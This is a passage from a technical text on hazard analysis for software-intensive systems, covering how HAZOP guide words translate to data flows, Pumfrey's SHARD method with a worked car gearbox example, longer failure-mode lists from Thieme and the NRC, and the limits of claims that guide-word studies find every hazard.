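The UK Ministry of Defence superseded Defence Standard 00-58 on 17 December 2004, the date on a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56. Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the new issue moved away from prescribing particular processes and instead required suppliers to justify the safety of their systems with explicit arguments and evidence. The matching dates suggest that the Ministry withdrew its HAZOP standard as part of this policy change, not because the method had failed on software.

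The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance still names HAZOP and the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) as the two techniques most suitable for groups identifying hazards, but it lets each project choose among many methods. Its page on HAZOP describes the method as mainly a tool for continuous processes, procedures and sequences of operations. Engineers who need detailed instructions for applying HAZOP to software therefore have to look elsewhere or consult the superseded standard.

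The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of the international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. On 10 March 2016 it withdrew that edition and issued the current one, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The IEC plans to leave the text unchanged until the edition's stability date of 2028. The stated technical changes from the first edition are small, consisting of clearer terminology and a better example of a study of a procedure.

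The 2001 edition calls the parts of a design intent "elements", while the new edition calls them "properties". The 2001 edition was also a guide to studies using its own specific set of guide words, whereas the IEC now labels its lists as examples. This suits analysts of software, who often need different words. Both editions include worked examples of an automatic train protection system and a control system for a valve.

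### Which words carry over to data

The 2001 edition of the BSI standard lists each guide word's meaning for a process plant beside its meaning for a programmable electronic system. We can test these meanings with the level controller on Kletz's feed line. Suppose a sensor sends the controller a stream of level readings from the settling tank, and the controller uses them to set the valve.

"No" carries over easily. In a plant it means no flow, and in a computer it means that no data or control signal passes. The team can look for causes much as before, such as a failed sensor, a broken wire or a program that has stopped. The effects need more thought than in a plant, where an empty pipe delivers nothing. A controller that gets no new reading may keep using the old one, or it may treat the missing reading as zero, as the car in the earlier example did when its speed sensor sent no signal.

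"Part of" also works well. For a pipe it can mean that one component of a mixture is missing, and for data it means the message is incomplete. In a plant with several tanks, a level reading might arrive without the label that identifies its tank. The controller could then adjust the wrong valve, even though the reading was correct.

"More" is harder to interpret. BSI takes it to mean that data passes at a higher rate than intended, so the controller would receive too many readings per second and might fail to keep up. But a team could just as reasonably take it to mean a reading higher than the true level, which would make the controller close the valve too far and cut off the reactor's feed. BSI's scheme puts this error under "other than", which covers all incorrect data, including readings that are too low and would overfill the tank. A team that stopped at "incorrect reading" could miss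 that high and low readings have opposite effects. If the message is a command such as "start the spare pump", it contains no quantity for "more" to increase.

BSI's table lists "reverse" as "Normally not relevant" for programmable electronics. Yet software can do the logical opposite of what the design intended, which is the general meaning of "reverse", even though data do not run backwards along a wire as liquid can in a pipe. For example, a programmer who confuses two signs in a calculation could make the controller open the valve as the tank fills, so that a safeguard against overfilling would cause it. A team that followed the table literally would skip the guide word that leads most directly to this hazard.

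Guiochet keeps both words from chemical plant studies but names the attribute first, as Fencott and Hebbron had recommended, so the team knows what each word refers to. A message in Guiochet's scheme has five attributes: its place in the order of messages, its timing, its sender and receiver, the condition for sending it, and the values it contains. "More" can then mean that the message goes out too often, reaches too many receivers, or contains values that are too high. "Reverse" can mean that messages come in the opposite order or that the sender and receiver have changed places.

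Guiochet also applies guide words to conditions that should hold before a task begins. In one project, a robotic walking frame helps frail patients stand up, and the robot should be in front of the patient before they try. Applying "no" to this condition gives a case where the robot is out of position and a patient who tries to stand may fall. Here the analyst examines an assumption about the world instead of a pipe, and could do so only because someone had written the assumption down.

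BSI advises teams to define and document how they interpret every combination, which can take a lot of work on a software project. The process industry had about thirty years to settle what its guide words meant. Software analysts had no comparable experience, and according to Pumfrey, a main worry about the early proposals was whether the same words could be interpreted for software at all. Pumfrey therefore took guide words from research on how computer systems fail, which led to the five used in SHARD: omission, commission, early, late and value.

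## SHARD: five ways a piece of information can go wrong

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a form of HAZOP for computer systems. Pumfrey did most of the development between 1994 and 1996, with trials at several British Aerospace companies. Analysts apply its five guide words to each flow of information in a design, much as a HAZOP team applies guide words to each pipe.

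The guide words come from research on computers that keep working when some of their parts fail. These researchers treat a system as a provider of services. A service is the delivery of one piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. A control unit that sends a speed reading ten times a second provides ten services a second, and any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

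### From failure classes to guide words

In *Design and Development of Algorithms for Fault Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1989), Ezhilchelvan defines a correct response more exactly, as part of a classification developed with Santosh Shrivastava. When an input requires an output, a component's response is correct if it delivers the right value and the delay between input and output lies between a set minimum and maximum. Five classes of failure follow from this definition.

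| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No output arrives | A communication link loses a message |
| Value | v differs from w, but d is within its limits | A link delivers a corrupted message on time |
| Timing | v equals w, but d is too short or too long | An overloaded processor produces the right answer late |
| Emission | The value, the timing or both are wrong | An overloaded processor produces a wrong answer late |
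| Byzantine | Any violation of the intended behaviour | A processor sends a message under another processor's identity |

Ezhilchelvan developed these classes because designers of fault-tolerant algorithms have to state exactly which kinds of failure they expect. Their assumption affects how much spare equipment a system needs. If processors can fail only by omission, any answer that arrives is right, so the system needs one more processor than the number expected to fail, or three to survive two failures. If processors can fail in any way at all (Byzantine failure), the working ones have to outvote the faulty ones, so the system needs at least five to survive two failures.

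The classes are also nested. An omission is a value failure with an empty value, or a timing failure with an infinite delay, so a system that can tolerate value failures can also tolerate omissions. This ordering reflects how hard each failure is to tolerate, not how much harm it does. A missing brake command is in the easiest class to tolerate but could still kill someone, so a hazard analyst has to ask about each class separately.

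Pumfrey based his guide words on a similar classification by Bondavalli and Simoncini, which treats value and timing separately. A value can be correct, detectably wrong, undetectably wrong or missing, and its timing can be correct, early, late or infinitely late. Pumfrey considers "missing" and "infinitely late" redundant because they describe the same event, so SHARD has the single guide word "omission" for both.

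Neither classification has a separate class for an output that should not have occurred. Ezhilchelvan's definitions begin with an input that requires an output, so an output without a valid input falls under "Byzantine", along with every other kind of misbehaviour. Hazard analysts need a separate class for such outputs, because brakes that act without a command can be as dangerous as brakes that fail to act. Function failure analysis covers these cases with the question "provided when not required", and Pumfrey added the word "commission" for them.

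Pumfrey began with six failure classes because he kept Bondavalli and Simoncini's distinction between coarse value errors, which the recipient can detect, and subtle ones, which it cannot. A reading of 900 km/h for a car's speed is a coarse error, while a reading of 66 km/h when the car is travelling at 60 is a subtle one. Pumfrey had chosen their classification for this distinction, since a system cannot respond to a failure that it cannot detect.

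The first version of SHARD used the six classes only as table headings. For each project, analysts filled in the table with more precise guide words, such as "out of range" for a coarse error in a number. Participants in a trial found these too restrictive, so Pumfrey dropped the table and used the six classes as guide words.

The distinction between coarse and subtle errors also caused trouble, because participants were unsure whether "detectable" meant that some check could catch the error or that the design already included one. Detectability also matters for every kind of failure. For example, a controller that expects a reading every tenth of a second can detect a missing one, but control room staff who receive a fire alarm once in ten years cannot tell when one has been lost. Pumfrey merged the two value words into one and gave detection its own column. For every deviation, analysts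 now ask whether any check could detect it, and then whether the design contains such a check.

### The five words and their variants

| Guide word | Meaning | Common variants |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service is never delivered | Total: nothing arrives. Partial: part of a message, or one of several related messages, is missing |
| Commission | A service is delivered when it is not required | Repetition: an expected message arrives again. Spurious: a wholly unintended message arrives |
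| Early | The service arrives sooner than intended | Absolute: early by the clock. Relative: early compared with another event |
| Late | The service arrives later than intended | Absolute or relative, as for "early" |
| Value | The information has the wrong content | None, because the possible errors depend on the application |

When a service repeats, an omission can be single (one missing reading), repeated (a run of missing readings, which may continue until the system stops) or periodic (every second or third reading is missing). These forms can need different protection. An alarm that sounds after three missing readings in a row will catch a long run, but it will never sound if the fault removes only every third reading, because each reading that arrives resets the count.

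Relative timing matters when an action has to be coordinated with another event. The arms of the mammography robot in the first section might slacken exactly on schedule, but if the imaging has overrun, they slacken early relative to the end of the imaging. An analyst who checked the action only against the clock would miss the error.

The guide words overlap, so analysts can often describe one fault in more than one way. Suppose a receiver should get four messages in the order A, B, C, D, but they arrive as A, B, D, C. One analyst could record that C was late relative to D, or that D was early relative to C. Another could record an omission, because C was missing from third place, and a commission, because D arrived there when it was not due.

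Pumfrey thinks timing is the more natural description of this example. But in a study of two missile launchers that exchange messages to avoid firing at the same time, he preferred omission and commission because they can describe any wrong sequence, including some that timing alone cannot. For example, if messages A, B and D arrive in that order but C never does, no message is merely late. Analysts can use either description if they use the same one throughout the study. Otherwise they may record the same fault twice, or miss it because each analyst expects it to be recorded under the other heading.

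Many control programs repeat a fixed cycle of tasks, and a similar overlap occurs at the boundary between cycles. A message that arrives at the wrong moment within its own cycle is early or late. If it arrives in the next cycle instead, it counts as both an omission from the cycle that needed it and a commission in the one that received it.

Sometimes a guide word has no meaning for a flow. An interrupt, for example, signals that an event has occurred but carries no data, so analysts enter "not applicable" for "value".

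SHARD offers the least help with the guide word "value", because Pumfrey found no variants of it that were useful across applications. Analysts have to work out for themselves that a reading could be too high, too low, frozen, in the wrong units or from the wrong sensor.

### The steps of an analysis

Pumfrey sets out ten steps:

1. Understand the design, including start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from faults such as a power cut.
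2. Select an information flow, beginning with the system's outputs.
3. Describe the flow and its intended behaviour.
4. Decide whether the intended behaviour is safe.
5. Use a guide word to suggest a deviation.
6. Investigate its causes.
7. Investigate its effects.
8. Examine how well the design detects the deviation, protects against it or limits its effects.
9. Decide whether the design is acceptable, and recommend changes if it is not.
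10. Summarise the findings.

Analysts repeat steps 5 to 9 for each guide word, and steps 2 to 9 for each flow.

Selecting a flow is difficult when one line on a drawing stands for several pieces of information. In Pumfrey's example of a lift, a single line from the controller to the motor could carry the required speed, the direction and the command to start or stop. Analysts should study each item separately, because a wrong direction has different effects from a wrong speed.

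For a telephone exchange, by contrast, analysts cannot predict what the callers will say, so they treat the content of each data packet as one item. To judge the effects of losing a packet, they assume it belongs to a call to the emergency services.

In step 3, analysts record what the data represent, how the system encodes them, when they should arrive and how they travel. How they travel can determine what an omission does. MASCOT, a family of design notations that Pumfrey used in developing SHARD, includes two common arrangements called a pool and a channel. In a pool, the sender overwrites a stored value, and any program can read the latest value at any time. In a channel, the receiving program waits until the sender delivers something. If the sender stops, a program reading from a pool carries on with old data and might steer a vehicle by out-of-date readings, while a program reading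 from a channel halts and might stop steering the vehicle.

### Asking whether the intended behaviour is safe

In step 4, analysts question the design intent itself. All five guide words suggest departures from that intent, so analysts could work through every word and still miss an accident that the intended behaviour would cause.

In the Airbus A320 accident described earlier, the software that blocked the thrust reversers followed its written conditions for recognising a landing. If an analyst had taken those conditions as the intended behaviour and applied "late" to the signal that releases the reversers, they would have looked for reasons the signal might come after the aircraft had met the conditions. By that standard, the signal in the accident was on time. The useful question was whether an aircraft could need reverse thrust on the runway without meeting the conditions.

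Analysts do this by comparing their description of the flow with the system's overall purpose and safety requirements. Pumfrey's standard is again the intent of the whole system, not its specification. If nobody has decided how the flow should behave in a circumstance such as a restart after a power cut, the analysts record a requirement to find out and return to the flow later.

Pumfrey also argues that Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava's failure classes can reasonably leave out normal behaviour, but that a safety analysis has to include it.

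Step 4 gives analysts no prompts for finding unsafe intentions. SHARD's five guide words are for finding departures from the intent, so in this step analysts depend on good safety requirements and their own knowledge of how people will use the system. STPA gives more help here because its analysts look for commands that could be unsafe even when the controller works as its designers intended.

### Tracing causes from one flow to the next

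As in HAZOP, analysts look for plausible causes of each deviation before they recommend any protection. If they find none, they record that as the reason for accepting the design. Pumfrey still advises briefly examining the deviation's effects, in case someone later discovers a cause.

The search follows the rule in fault tree analysis of finding the immediate cause before looking for more distant ones. Suppose the software that calculates a car's speed receives no input. The immediate cause is that the electronics between the sensor and the software have produced no output, although a broken sensor is the more obvious explanation. An analyst who goes straight to the sensor may overlook a failure in the electronics or a broken wire on either side of them.

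SHARD also borrows a way of grouping causes as primary, secondary or command. The examples below concern a speed reading sent from a car's control unit to its gearbox controller.

- A primary cause is a fault in the flow itself. The cable may break, or the program that produces the reading may contain a mistake that traps it in an endless loop. The program that starts the transfer can also fail. This may be a different program from the one that produces the data, as when the gearbox controller fetches the reading.
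- A secondary cause lies outside the flow but affects it. The processor may fail, or the control unit may receive the wrong number of pulses from the sensor and calculate the wrong speed from them.
- In a command cause, the flow is able to work but receives the wrong instruction. A faulty signal may switch the control unit into a test mode, or the operating system may never give the program its turn on the processor.

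The grouping is useful because it prompts programmers, who tend to think first of mistakes in their own code, to consider bad inputs, failing hardware and the operating system as well. Pumfrey first assumed that analysts could study application software separately from the hardware and operating system beneath it. He gave up that assumption after a study of a computer-assisted braking system, in which several safety features depended on the timing of tasks on three linked processors.

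A failure can change form as it passes through a system. Pumfrey describes a chain in which function A collects raw data, function B filters them and places the result in a store, and function C reads the store. If A stops, B has nothing to filter, so B fails by omission too. But the store still holds the last result. If C cannot detect that this result is old, it will calculate correctly but produce an output that no longer matches the real world, so the omission at A becomes a value failure at C. If C can detect the missing update, it might estimate the present value from earlier ones or report a fault.

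This is why analysts cannot assume that a missing input will lead to a missing output. Fenelon devised Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation to describe such changes. It represents each part of a system as a box containing a short formula that links incoming failures to outgoing ones. For example, a formula might specify that the box produces no output if two of its inputs are both late. Pumfrey considers the notation powerful, but notes that nobody has published a detailed method for using it to analyse a system.

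In SHARD, analysts record the links in words and cross-references. For each deviation inside the system, they describe the effect only as far as the function or store that receives the data, and the entry for the next flow continues from there. Deviations seldom disappear, because even a function that detects and reports a bad input is no longer doing its normal job. The main exception is a voter, a component that compares several versions of the same data and can ignore one that disagrees with the rest.

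### Why analysts start with the outputs

Defence Standard 00-58 recommends working forwards from a system's inputs, but Pumfrey recommends working backwards from its outputs, because a computer system can contribute to a hazard only through what it sends out. If no deviation in an output is hazardous, the internal flows that serve only that output cannot cause a hazard either, and analysts can cover each in one line.

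In the function failure analysis of the car, bad speed data had no significant safety effect on the engine controller. Suppose the control unit contained ten internal flows that served only the engine controller. An analyst working forwards would need at least 50 entries, one for each combination of guide word and flow, and would have to trace each deviation through the system to find that none mattered, which an analyst who had started with the output would already know.

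The shortcut has a limit because functions can affect each other without exchanging data. A harmless calculation that uses too much processor time could delay a critical one. Analysts who dismiss the harmless flow need to look for this problem among the command causes of the critical flow.

Working backwards also makes the effects easier to describe. Pumfrey observed that analysts find it harder to identify the effects of a deviation than its causes, except at the outputs, where the effects are physical and usually obvious. For example, a wrong value moves a motor to the wrong position, and missing data leave a gap on a display. Once analysts have recorded these effects, they can describe an internal deviation by the output deviation it causes. When they work forwards, they tend to jump from the internal deviation straight to its final effect without recording the steps in between.

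A system's inputs and outputs also change less than its interior when designers revise it, so Pumfrey suggests analysing both quickly before anyone proposes an internal design. Designers learn from the outputs which deviations they have to prevent, and from the inputs how far they can trust the data they will receive.

### One flow through all five guide words

Suppose the designers of Pumfrey's imaginary car decide that the control unit will send the gearbox controller a new speed reading every tenth of a second. The gearbox controller stores the latest reading and uses it, with data from the engine, to choose a gear. The table is based on this design. Its figures and recommendations are invented, but some of the effects come from Pumfrey's analyses of the car.

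| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Readings stop while the car is moving | Broken cable; program stuck in a loop | Gearbox relies on an old speed and may choose an unsuitable gear | Possible by timing the gap between readings; no check in the design | After three missed readings, use engine data alone and warn the driver |
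| Commission (repetition) | The same reading arrives twice | Control unit sends it again after interference on the cable | None, because the copy replaces an identical reading | Not needed | Accept |
| Commission (spurious) | A workshop test speed arrives on the road | Control unit enters test mode by mistake | Gearbox may select a low gear at high speed and lock the wheels | Difficult, because a test speed can look like a real one | Make test mode impossible unless workshop equipment is connected |
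| Early | A reading arrives before the gearbox controller has started up | Control unit starts faster | Reading is lost, but another follows in a tenth of a second | Not needed | Accept, provided the gearbox stays in neutral until it has a reading |
| Late | Every reading arrives half a second late | Other tasks delay the sending program | Gearbox acts on an old speed | Not possible by timing the gaps, which remain regular | Attach the time of measurement; reject readings more than a fifth of a second old |
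| Value (far too low) | Speed reads zero while the car is moving | Dead sensor, which the control unit treats as a stationary car | Gearbox may select too low a gear, lock the wheels or damage the transmission | Possible by comparison with engine speed and load | Run this check in the control unit; send "no valid reading" if it fails |
| Value (slightly too high) | Speed reads 10% too high | Wrong number of sensor teeth in the settings | Gear changes come at slightly the wrong speed | Very difficult on the road | Check the setting during manufacture |

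The rows for "omission" and "late" show why one check may not be enough. The gearbox controller can detect missing readings by checking for gaps, but this check would miss a constant half-second delay, because the readings would still arrive ten times a second. The delay would hardly matter at a steady speed. But a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, loses 4 metres per second in half a second, so the gearbox would be using a speed about 14 km/h too high.

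The check for three missed readings would also overlook a fault that removed every third reading. The gap between readings would then never exceed a fifth of a second, so the analysts might accept this limitation. They should record that reason, because it would no longer hold if someone later reduced the rate to one reading a second.

In step 4, the analyst might already have noticed that the design uses zero to mean both that the car is stationary and that the sensor is silent, which is questionable even when everything works. The analyst still has to complete the "value" row for the design as it stands. Pumfrey forbids analysts to assume that someone has made a change, even an obvious correction, because the analysis would then describe a design that does not exist.

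Pumfrey's order of preference for changes is to eliminate the hazard, make it less likely, limit its effects and, as a last resort, warn someone. Making test mode impossible on the road removes the cause of the spurious reading. Warning the driver is weaker protection, so the table combines it with a different way of choosing gears.

The recommended changes need analysis too. Once each reading carries its time of measurement, that time can also be missing or wrong. If the clocks in the two units drift apart, the gearbox controller could reject good readings as too old, in which case the protection against lateness would have caused an omission.

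### What longer lists add and cost

Several later authors have proposed longer lists of prompts for software. In *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues collected failure modes from eight earlier publications and removed those that were really causes or effects. They give the total as 29 in their abstract, but their tables contain 28. Six of these concern a function's own work, such as doing something extra or mishandling a fault it has detected. Seven concern its interaction with other functions and files, four concern timing, and eleven concern values. Many have subtypes. For example, "incorrect value" is divided into too high, too low, opposite and zero.

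These subtypes provide some of the guidance that SHARD lacks. Thieme and colleagues explain that "incorrect value" alone would cover most of the value failures but is often too generic to be useful. They tested their list on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps the operator of an underwater robot avoid collisions. One of its functions fetches data about the robot and nearby obstacles from a database twice a second.

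A developer and a risk analyst recorded 36 failure modes for this function alone, and left out further value failures to keep the table short. In one, the list of obstacles freezes and keeps showing nothing to hit. In another, the three coordinates of the robot's position arrive in the wrong order. In a third, the program accepts a missing value as valid. SHARD analysts could place all three under "value" or "omission", but they would have to think of the frozen list and the swapped coordinates themselves.

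Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their method is time-consuming. The function has eight outputs, so applying SHARD's five words to each would give 40 prompts, before any variants. Applying the 15 timing and value modes to each would give 120, with the other 13 modes still to apply. The developer and the analyst considered only the combinations that seemed relevant, which brings back some of the dependence on judgement that a longer list should reduce. Thieme and colleagues suggest that a computer tool could do part of the work.

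The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* compares eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems and combines them into a list of nine. The first four closely match SHARD: no output on demand, output without demand, incorrect value, and output at the wrong time. The other five are wrong duration, intermittent output, rapid fluctuation, interference with another system, and Byzantine behaviour.

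Most of the additional entries could count as special cases of the first four. A fluctuating output, for instance, has the wrong value at any given moment. The NRC lists them separately because they may have different consequences or need a different recovery. A rapidly changing signal may wear out a valve, whereas a steady wrong signal keeps it in the wrong position.

Interference and Byzantine behaviour are harder to find with SHARD because analysts study one flow at a time. Interference occurs when one part of a system produces the right output at the right time but still disturbs another part, perhaps through shared memory. An analyst applying the five guide words would find nothing wrong with the first part's flows. Pumfrey developed a separate method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis, to examine how software and hardware interact through shared resources.

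Byzantine behaviour can include sending different information to different recipients. Ezhilchelvan gives the example of processors voting on a decision. In a close vote, one faulty processor can send "yes" to some of the others and "no" to the rest, making the working processors reach opposite conclusions. A SHARD analyst would record a possible wrong value on each flow, but might not consider what happens when the values differ.

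The longer lists are still incomplete. Several experts told the NRC that nobody is likely to identify every failure mode of even a moderately complex digital system. The NRC concluded that its nine modes could help engineers design a system and diagnose its faults, but might not be suitable for judging the system's safety. Many aerospace and car companies begin with two or three generic failure modes, much like the questions of function failure analysis. The NRC considered such short lists too uninformative for judging the safety of highly interconnected nuclear systems.

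## How prompts reach hazards nobody had listed, and which they miss

Guide words can lead analysts to hazards that are on no checklist because they name general ways of going wrong rather than specific hazards. Analysts apply each word to each flow in a design, which may raise a question nobody has asked before. Nine flows and SHARD's five guide words give 45 questions, even without the variants. The analysts have to supply the answers, so the method is limited by their knowledge and imagination.

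### Three senses of "not anticipated"

People may call a hazard unanticipated because it is missing from the existing hazard list, because a specialist knows about it but the designers do not, or because nobody knows about it.

Guide words are most dependable when the team knows enough to find a hazard but hasn't thought of it. Anyone who understood the mammography robot could see that a patient might fall if its arms slackened too early, once the guide word "early" prompted them to think about it.

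Only some of the Mars Polar Lander engineers knew about the false touchdown signals. An analyst applying "commission" to the touchdown signal would have asked what could produce it before landing, and an engineer who knew the legs could have answered. The guide word would have helped only if that engineer took part in the study or the analysts knew whom to ask. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, report a related warning from Trevor Kletz about automating these studies: a serious hazard may depend on a condition that one team member knows about but no drawing shows.

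In *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) use the term "unknown knowns" for hazards that are on record but that the analysts don't know about. In 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people. The worst case in the factory's safety reports was a fire, although similar explosions had happened decades earlier. Paltrinieri and colleagues conclude that even expert analysts are likely to overlook such a scenario if they lack the specific experience. They propose searching records of past accidents and research after an ordinary hazard study, and adding whatever the study missed.

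Engineers can sometimes protect against a deviation without knowing its cause. If a gearbox controller can cope with losing its speed readings, it can cope whether the cause is a broken cable or an undiscovered electrical effect. Function failure analysis has an advantage here because its analysts do not need a cause before they ask for protection. Baybutt (2003) argues in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* that hazard studies cannot, by definition, address new phenomena or previously unknown ways of failing, which is slightly too pessimistic. But no method of this kind can help if the harmful effect itself is unknown, as when nobody has discovered that a material is poisonous.

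### Pumfrey's four sets of deviations

In the study of two missile launchers described earlier, engineers were unsure how seriously to take the deviations that the guide words suggested. Pumfrey drew a diagram of four overlapping sets to explain:

- Possible deviations are all the ways in which the system could really depart from its intended behaviour. Only an observer with complete knowledge could list them.
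- Actual deviations are the possible ones that will happen during testing or service.
- Suggested deviations are the ones analysts consider because of the guide words.
- Expected deviations are the suggested ones for which analysts find a credible cause.

Ideally, analysts would expect exactly the deviations that are possible. In practice the two sets differ, because analysts work from an unfinished design and incomplete knowledge. The table gives invented examples of how they could differ for the speed reading in Pumfrey's imaginary car.

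| Deviation | Did analysts suggest it? | Did they find a cause? | Is it possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings stop | Yes | Yes, a broken cable | Yes | Found |
| Speed arrives in miles per hour instead of kilometres per hour | No | Not considered | Yes, after an update meant for another country | Missed because nobody suggested it |
| A workshop test speed arrives on the road | Yes | No | Yes, through a damp connector | Missed because analysts dismissed it |
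| The same reading arrives twice | Yes | Yes, interference | No, because the receiving hardware discards copies | Unnecessary protection |

The two misses need different remedies. More specific prompts or a second team might have raised the possibility of wrong units. The analysts did discuss the test speed, but they didn't know how damp affects the connector. Analysts examine detection and protection only for deviations they expect, so every dismissal depends on what the team knows about causes.

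Baybutt gives several reasons why teams dismiss too many scenarios. Teams tend to judge a scenario not credible if no member has experienced it, and years of trouble-free operation strengthen this tendency. Members who doubt a scenario may also persuade the others.

A dismissal can also be right when the team makes it and become wrong later. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. A HAZOP team that shared the belief could have suggested an unwanted chemical reaction and then rejected it for lack of a cause.

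### The argument for completeness

Some descriptions of HAZOP promise a great deal. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, states that guide words "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". Primatech, a process safety consultancy, makes the narrower claim that a standard guide word applied to some parameter can generate any conceivable deviation from design intent. For software, an argument for completeness needs five premises:

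1. Software can contribute to harm only through its outputs.
2. Every harmful output is either a deviation from the design intent or the result of an unsafe intention.
3. The guide words cover every way of deviating.
4. Analysts can work out everything that each guide word could mean for the flow they are studying.
5. Analysts can recognise a harmful effect when they come to it.

If all five were true, analysts who applied every guide word to every output and checked every intention would find every hazard the software could contribute to.

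Pumfrey relies on the premise about outputs when he advises analysts to work backwards from them. But software can also have side effects, such as delaying a more important program or keeping a processor so busy that a battery overheats. The usual reply is to draw the boundary around the whole computer, so that the delay counts as a late output and the heat as another output. The premise then holds, but analysts still have to realise that heat belongs on the list of outputs, and a data-flow diagram doesn't show it.

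By definition, a harmful output either deviates from what the designers intended or matches an unsafe intention, as when software blocked the A320's thrust reversers. The difficulty is with outputs that nobody thought to include. At Moerdijk, the operators had no information about how fast the temperature was rising. If a design contains no such reading, analysts have no flow to which they can apply "omission". A defender of the argument can call running the plant without that information an unsafe intention. That is logically sound but of little practical help, because SHARD has no prompts for finding unsafe intentions.

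The claim that SHARD's guide words cover every deviation follows from its definition of a service. If a service is due, either it arrives or there is an omission. If it arrives, it is early, late or on time, and its value is right or wrong. If no service is due, anything that arrives is a commission. The only other possibilities are that a due service arrives on time with the right value, or that nothing arrives when nothing is due, and both are correct.

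A correct message can go to the wrong recipient. Analysts can deal with this by treating delivery to each recipient as a separate service, so that a misdirected message is an omission for the intended recipient and a commission for the actual one. A harder case is two cockpit displays that each show an altitude within the permitted error but disagree with each other. This is a deviation only if the design intent requires the displays to agree.

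### Logical and practical coverage

Logical coverage is easy to achieve, since a list with the single word "wrong" would cover every deviation. Such a list would be almost useless, because practical coverage also requires someone to think of the particular deviation that matters.

Suppose the car sends its speed as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. If only one is correct at a given moment, the guide word "value" covers the 65,535 wrong ones. Analysts can't examine each of these, so they group them into cases such as "too high", "too low" and "zero". If they never consider a reading in the wrong units, they may miss the resulting hazard even though "value" covers that error.

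The HAZOP guide words need similar work. Primatech points out that "as well as flow" means nothing until the team asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. The liquid could react to form a solid polymer that blocks the pipe, or it could foam. A chemist might suggest both immediately, but a team without one might write "not applicable".

The premise about interpretation is therefore much weaker than the three before it. Guiochet warns that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently. Participants in one of Pumfrey's trials concluded that guide words matter most as "discussion starters", and that teams should be free to interpret them in new ways. Primatech finds that teams often instead choose parameters from a checklist without fully considering the design intent. In *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, Primatech accepts that HAZOP may be able to identify hazards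 thoroughly in theory but considers this unlikely in practice. It also warns that the method's apparent structure can create a false sense of security.

Longer lists help only up to a point, because people get tired. Baybutt mentions a published 46-page checklist and argues that using it throughout a study would exhaust the team and quickly cancel the benefit. He also describes teams relaxing after they find one serious hazard and moving on before they have finished examining that part of the plant.

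The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, had pairs of equally expert teams study the same plant units. Each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' misses were independent, both would overlook only 0.25% of the major scenarios (5% of 5%). But two teams with similar training are likely to miss some of the same hazards, and comparing their results cannot reveal those.

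Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, give a much less comforting figure. They report that researchers looking back after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. This figure probably makes the method look worse than it is, because a hazard that analysts find and engineers remove does not cause an incident. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the share of all hazards that a study finds.

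The last premise, that analysts can recognise a harmful effect, did not hold at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005. A tank overflowed, and the fuel formed a vapour cloud that exploded, causing about £1 billion of damage. Overfilling is one of the easiest deviations to think of, and "more flow" leads to it in Kletz's example of the hydrocarbon feed line. But Paltrinieri (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, explains that neither the industry nor the authorities thought an overfilled tank could produce such a cloud. They expected nothing worse than a large fire in a pool of fuel. Yet vapour cloud explosions had occurred at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s, according to Paltrinieri and colleagues.

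Pumfrey's four sets sort deviations by whether they have a credible cause, so they do not capture this kind of miss. An overflow can be possible and expected, and the team can still badly underestimate its effects. The remedy is again to look for evidence outside the team, especially in records of past accidents.

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, proposes that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, a more useful standard than finding every hazard. A complete record of a guide-word study partly meets this standard. If the entries for "value" cover only high and low readings, a reviewer can see that nobody considered the units. But the record cannot show which flows are missing from the diagram.

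### Combinations of failures

The argument so far covers deviations one at a time, but many serious accidents require two or more. ASEMS Online lists HAZOP's focus on single failures as a disadvantage, although the same page also describes its coverage as complete.

Pumfrey's study of a computer-assisted braking system examined 73 deviations on nine main data flows. Those deviations form 2,628 possible pairs and 62,196 possible groups of three. Spending ten minutes on each pair would take 438 hours, while the whole study, including a redesign and much repeated analysis, took about 300. At the same rate, the groups of three would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

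Besides lacking time, teams find combinations of failures hard to predict. Baybutt compares the task to guessing which colours someone will draw from a bag of coloured balls. The possible colours of one ball are easy to name, but the combinations of several are much harder to list and to judge for likelihood. Teams do this without calculations, and they tend to dismiss a scenario as not credible when it needs several events. Because engineers design plants so that the worst accidents require several failures, teams are most likely to dismiss the scenarios with the worst consequences. HAZOP also divides a plant into sections, so a combination is harder to see when its parts begin in different sections.

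Analysts can avoid much of this work because most pairs do not interact. If only six of the 73 deviations can affect a particular brake command, analysts studying that command have 15 pairs to consider. Fault trees allow this kind of selection because they include only the combinations that could cause one unwanted event, and ASEMS Online recommends them for this purpose. Guide-word studies already cover some pairs. For example, analysts may ask what happens if the speed signal fails and the check that should detect the failure does not work.

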